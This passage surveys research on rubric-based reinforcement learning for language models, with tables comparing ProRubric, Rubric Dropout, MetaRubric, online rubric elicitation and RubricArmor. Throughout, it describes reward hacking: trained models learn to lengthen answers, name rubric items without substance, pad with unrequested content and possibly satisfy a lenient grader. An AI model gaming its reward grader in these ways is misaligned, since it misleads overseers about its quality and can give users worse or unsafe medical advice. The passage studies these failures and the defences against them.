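| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Triple weight on critical criteria, none on formatting or duplicates | 25.3 | 32.0 |
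| Weak penalty for departing from the original model | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Strong penalty for departing from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this result doesn't show that length is harmless. The strong penalty preserved appropriateness mainly because the model learned little under it.

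The training questions don't seem to be the cause either. Training the model to imitate ready-made answers from the same public collection, each the best of six according to a rubric, raised its appropriateness to 66.3. So choosing among a few answers with a rubric did no harm here, but optimising against one did. In repeat runs of the optimisation, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

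The test of the grader is less complete, because the experiments changed the judge used for evaluation but never the grader used for training. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader, gave scores that fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it, and this share rose to about 45% after training. The model may therefore have learned partly to satisfy a lenient grader, and the experiments can't rule that out.

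### All-or-nothing groups

The paper's repair, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of it. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i, which means avoiding the behaviour if the criterion is a penalty, and 0 otherwise. Then

group score = the product of qᵢ over the group's criteria,

group weight = the sum of |wᵢ| over the group's criteria,

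reward = Σ (group weight × group score) / Σ group weight.

In the bicarbonate example, the safe answer and the answer recommending five times the safe dose tied at 0.43. Suppose one group contains the criteria for recommending about 150 units, explaining why the first dose is partial, and not giving the full dose without a warning. Its weight is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. The other four criteria form a second group, with a weight of 13. The unsafe answer fails both groups and scores 0. The safe answer satisfies only the first group and scores 10/23, or 0.43.

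This depends on which criteria are grouped together. If the criterion about recognising severe acidosis moved to the first group, the safe answer would also fail both groups, and the two answers would tie again, this time at zero.

Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. If the model meets each criterion independently, raising its chance of meeting criterion i increases the expected reward at the rate

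(group's share of the total weight) × (chance that the answer meets the rest of the group).

If the model has a 10% chance of meeting the other criteria in a group, meeting an easy one raises its expected score by only a tenth of the group's weight. Meeting the last criterion in a nearly complete group raises it by almost the full weight.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) also accounts for dependencies between criteria, but represents them with a graph, so an answer can't earn full credit for a criterion whose prerequisite it missed. Someone has to identify the dependencies to build the graph, whereas ProRubric only needs the criteria to be grouped.

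### Failure clauses

A group of criteria can't penalise something that none of them mention. ProRubric therefore has a language model rewrite each group as a paragraph ending in a failure clause, which lists conditions that cancel the group's credit. These clauses can in effect add missing criteria.

One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups:

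| Group | Weight | The group fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | omits CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

Many of the conditions in these clauses still concern omissions, such as leaving out advice not to eat or drink. The clauses reduce but don't remove the imbalance between things to include and things to avoid.

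Points from some groups can also still make up for failing another. An answer that fails the emergency group but satisfies the other three groups scores 174/233, or 0.75. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Under that rule, the accident answer would score zero if urgent care were marked as essential.

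Strict scoring rules can leave a model with little to learn from, because training compares several answers to the same question and a strict rule may give them all the same reward. In the ProRubric experiments, when all criteria were in one group, the answers within about two-thirds of these sets received identical rewards.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers and scored the edited versions with each reward to see which edits raised the score. Score changes are in points out of 100.

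| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for merely naming things, and ProRubric imposed a substantial penalty for the needless test. But deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score only slightly under all three, even though grouping was supposed to prevent this failure.

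### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

The training results support both explanations.

| Scoring rule | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
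| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, which is good evidence that adding up the scores caused part of the loss. The groups don't have to be all-or-nothing, since a version with partial credit for each group worked as well as ProRubric. Asking the grader to read the whole list and give one score also worked as well. The improvement came from no longer scoring each criterion separately and summing the results.

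Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping. The criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric brought the total recovery to 17.1 points, or 61% of the loss. Missing criteria therefore matter too, and repairing the sum doesn't make up for them.

This comparison favours the extra criterion in two ways. The criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the evaluation, so the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric. It also carries between a sixth and a third of the total weight, far more than an ordinary criterion. It seems to work mainly by discouraging long answers. The training grader failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. The failure rate rose to 82% when the researchers added terms from the rubric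 to the answers, but only to 57% when they deleted each answer's key sentence.

Even with the extra criterion, appropriateness stayed below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Judges without a rubric gave conflicting results on which model was better. Excluding ties, GPT-5.6-luna rated the untrained model above ProRubric in 80% of medical comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 33%.

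The model that imitated ready-made answers scored higher than ProRubric on appropriateness, at 66.3, and about the same on coverage. But its score on a separate medical exam fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's hardly changed.

### Why the damage depends on the subject

The researchers also scored answers in four subjects against the same general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unnecessary material. The first two columns show the change in this score after training. The last two show how much two kinds of addition raise the weighted sum.

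| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medical rubrics reward both kinds of addition most, and medicine was affected most. Many science criteria require a derivation, so naming a concept does not satisfy them, but the model can still raise its score by adding correct material that nobody requested. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with ProRubric's 7.5. The wording of the criteria therefore mattered more in science than in medicine.

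Writing doesn't fit this explanation. Its rubrics rewarded extra substance almost as much as the medical rubrics did, yet the answers improved, and both judges without a rubric preferred the trained model. The paper doesn't explain why. A scoring rule that harms medical advice may therefore be acceptable for stories, so developers have to test each subject separately.

### Hiding criteria at random

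Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, keeps the weighted sum but hides a random part of the rubric at each training step. It typically removes 30% to 50% of the criteria and always keeps at least three. It scores every answer to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between answers stays fair. A tidy summary that earns credit for "well-organized" then raises the score only when that criterion is present.

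On average, hiding criteria doesn't change which answers training favours. It adds noise, which is largest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

The table shows a stronger grader's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, using questions and rubrics that weren't part of training.

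| Subject | Criteria hidden | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores changed little, but the model lost less of its progress as training continued. Stopping training at the right moment would give much of the same benefit, but finding that moment takes a strong grader, which cost about 20 times as much here. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria made the average score late in training slightly worse than hiding none.

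Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and hides them together. It raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Nearly all of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter medical model. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, while training without dropout scored 23.2. The medical gains may therefore be partly due to chance, although the 7-point gain in science is larger than the difference between the two dropout runs.

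Rubric Dropout makes the listed criteria harder to exploit individually. It can't reveal a missing criterion, because every reduced rubric contains only criteria from the original.

### Clarifying criteria during training

MetaRubric, which Fan and Yoon published in October 2026, is meant to stop graders from giving credit for content that isn't there. For each criterion, the grader scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. A model that notes that medical guidelines vary by region but doesn't ask where the patient lives therefore can't get full credit for asking.

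After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. A language model also uses the policy's answers to find ambiguous criteria and reword them. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference graders and a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

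On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, MetaRubric improved accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over a standard training algorithm with a fixed rubric. Its advantage over newer training algorithms was much smaller. For the smallest model, MetaRubric reached 72.0%, the standard algorithm 51.6% and the best alternative 70.8%. The results come from one run per setting.

The revised rubric was not enough by itself. When the researchers trained a new model on the final version from the start, it achieved only 5.0% of MetaRubric's gain on a hard set of HealthBench questions and 20.7% on a dental imaging test. They suggest the revisions helped partly because the changes matched the mistakes the model was making at the time.

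Rewording a rubric with MetaRubric can't add a criterion nobody thought of, because the method rejects revisions that change a requirement. MetaRubric does lower the reward for unsupported claims and irrelevant padding anywhere in the answer, which covers some faults the rubric leaves out, but Fan and Yoon chose those general checks in advance.

### Finding new criteria by comparing answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version, looks for meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and writes new criteria for them. Eight comparisons typically produce about eight new criteria for a question.

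For instance, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide might reward only the statement that limewater turns milky. Two answers might both say this, but one also explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. The rubric scores them equally, but comparing the answers can produce a criterion that separates them.

The researchers also derived a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, then

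error in the training update ≤ c × (total absolute weight of the unlisted criteria),

where c depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a correct criterion with the right weight lowers this limit, but the bound gives no protection against a bad new criterion. Revising the list as the policy changes resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule for updating a proxy, except that a language model now chooses the additions.

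The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, before and after correcting for length.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed rubrics plus new criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% |

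On another test, Arena-Hard, the new criteria raised the win rate from 52.4% to 56.5%. But most of the AlpacaEval gain disappeared after the correction, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers.

This method can find a criterion that the rubric's writers missed, but only if the compared answers differ on that criterion. If both versions of the model always invent a citation, comparing their answers won't expose the problem. The language model also has to recognise which difference matters.

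### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria without waiting for the policy to exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, published in October 2026, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a bad answer that it expects to satisfy the whole rubric.
2. A grader checks that the answer receives full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
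3. A repair model changes the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The grader checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria remain valid.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. RubricArmor adds a check that catches the error.

In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics written directly by a language model identified the better answer 70.1% of the time. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. RubricArmor's accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

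They then trained three small models on rubrics from several methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with directly written rubrics and 33.6% with RubricArmor's. These tests show that RubricArmor's rubrics were more useful, but they don't measure whether a model would exploit those rubrics in a longer run.

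RubricArmor can add a requirement that the original writer missed, but in practice it mostly improved existing criteria. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. In the main experiments, the same language model acted as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so the four roles shared the same gaps in knowledge. If that model treated the full dose of bicarbonate as safe, it would be unlikely to attack the rubric with that answer or to recognise it as defective.
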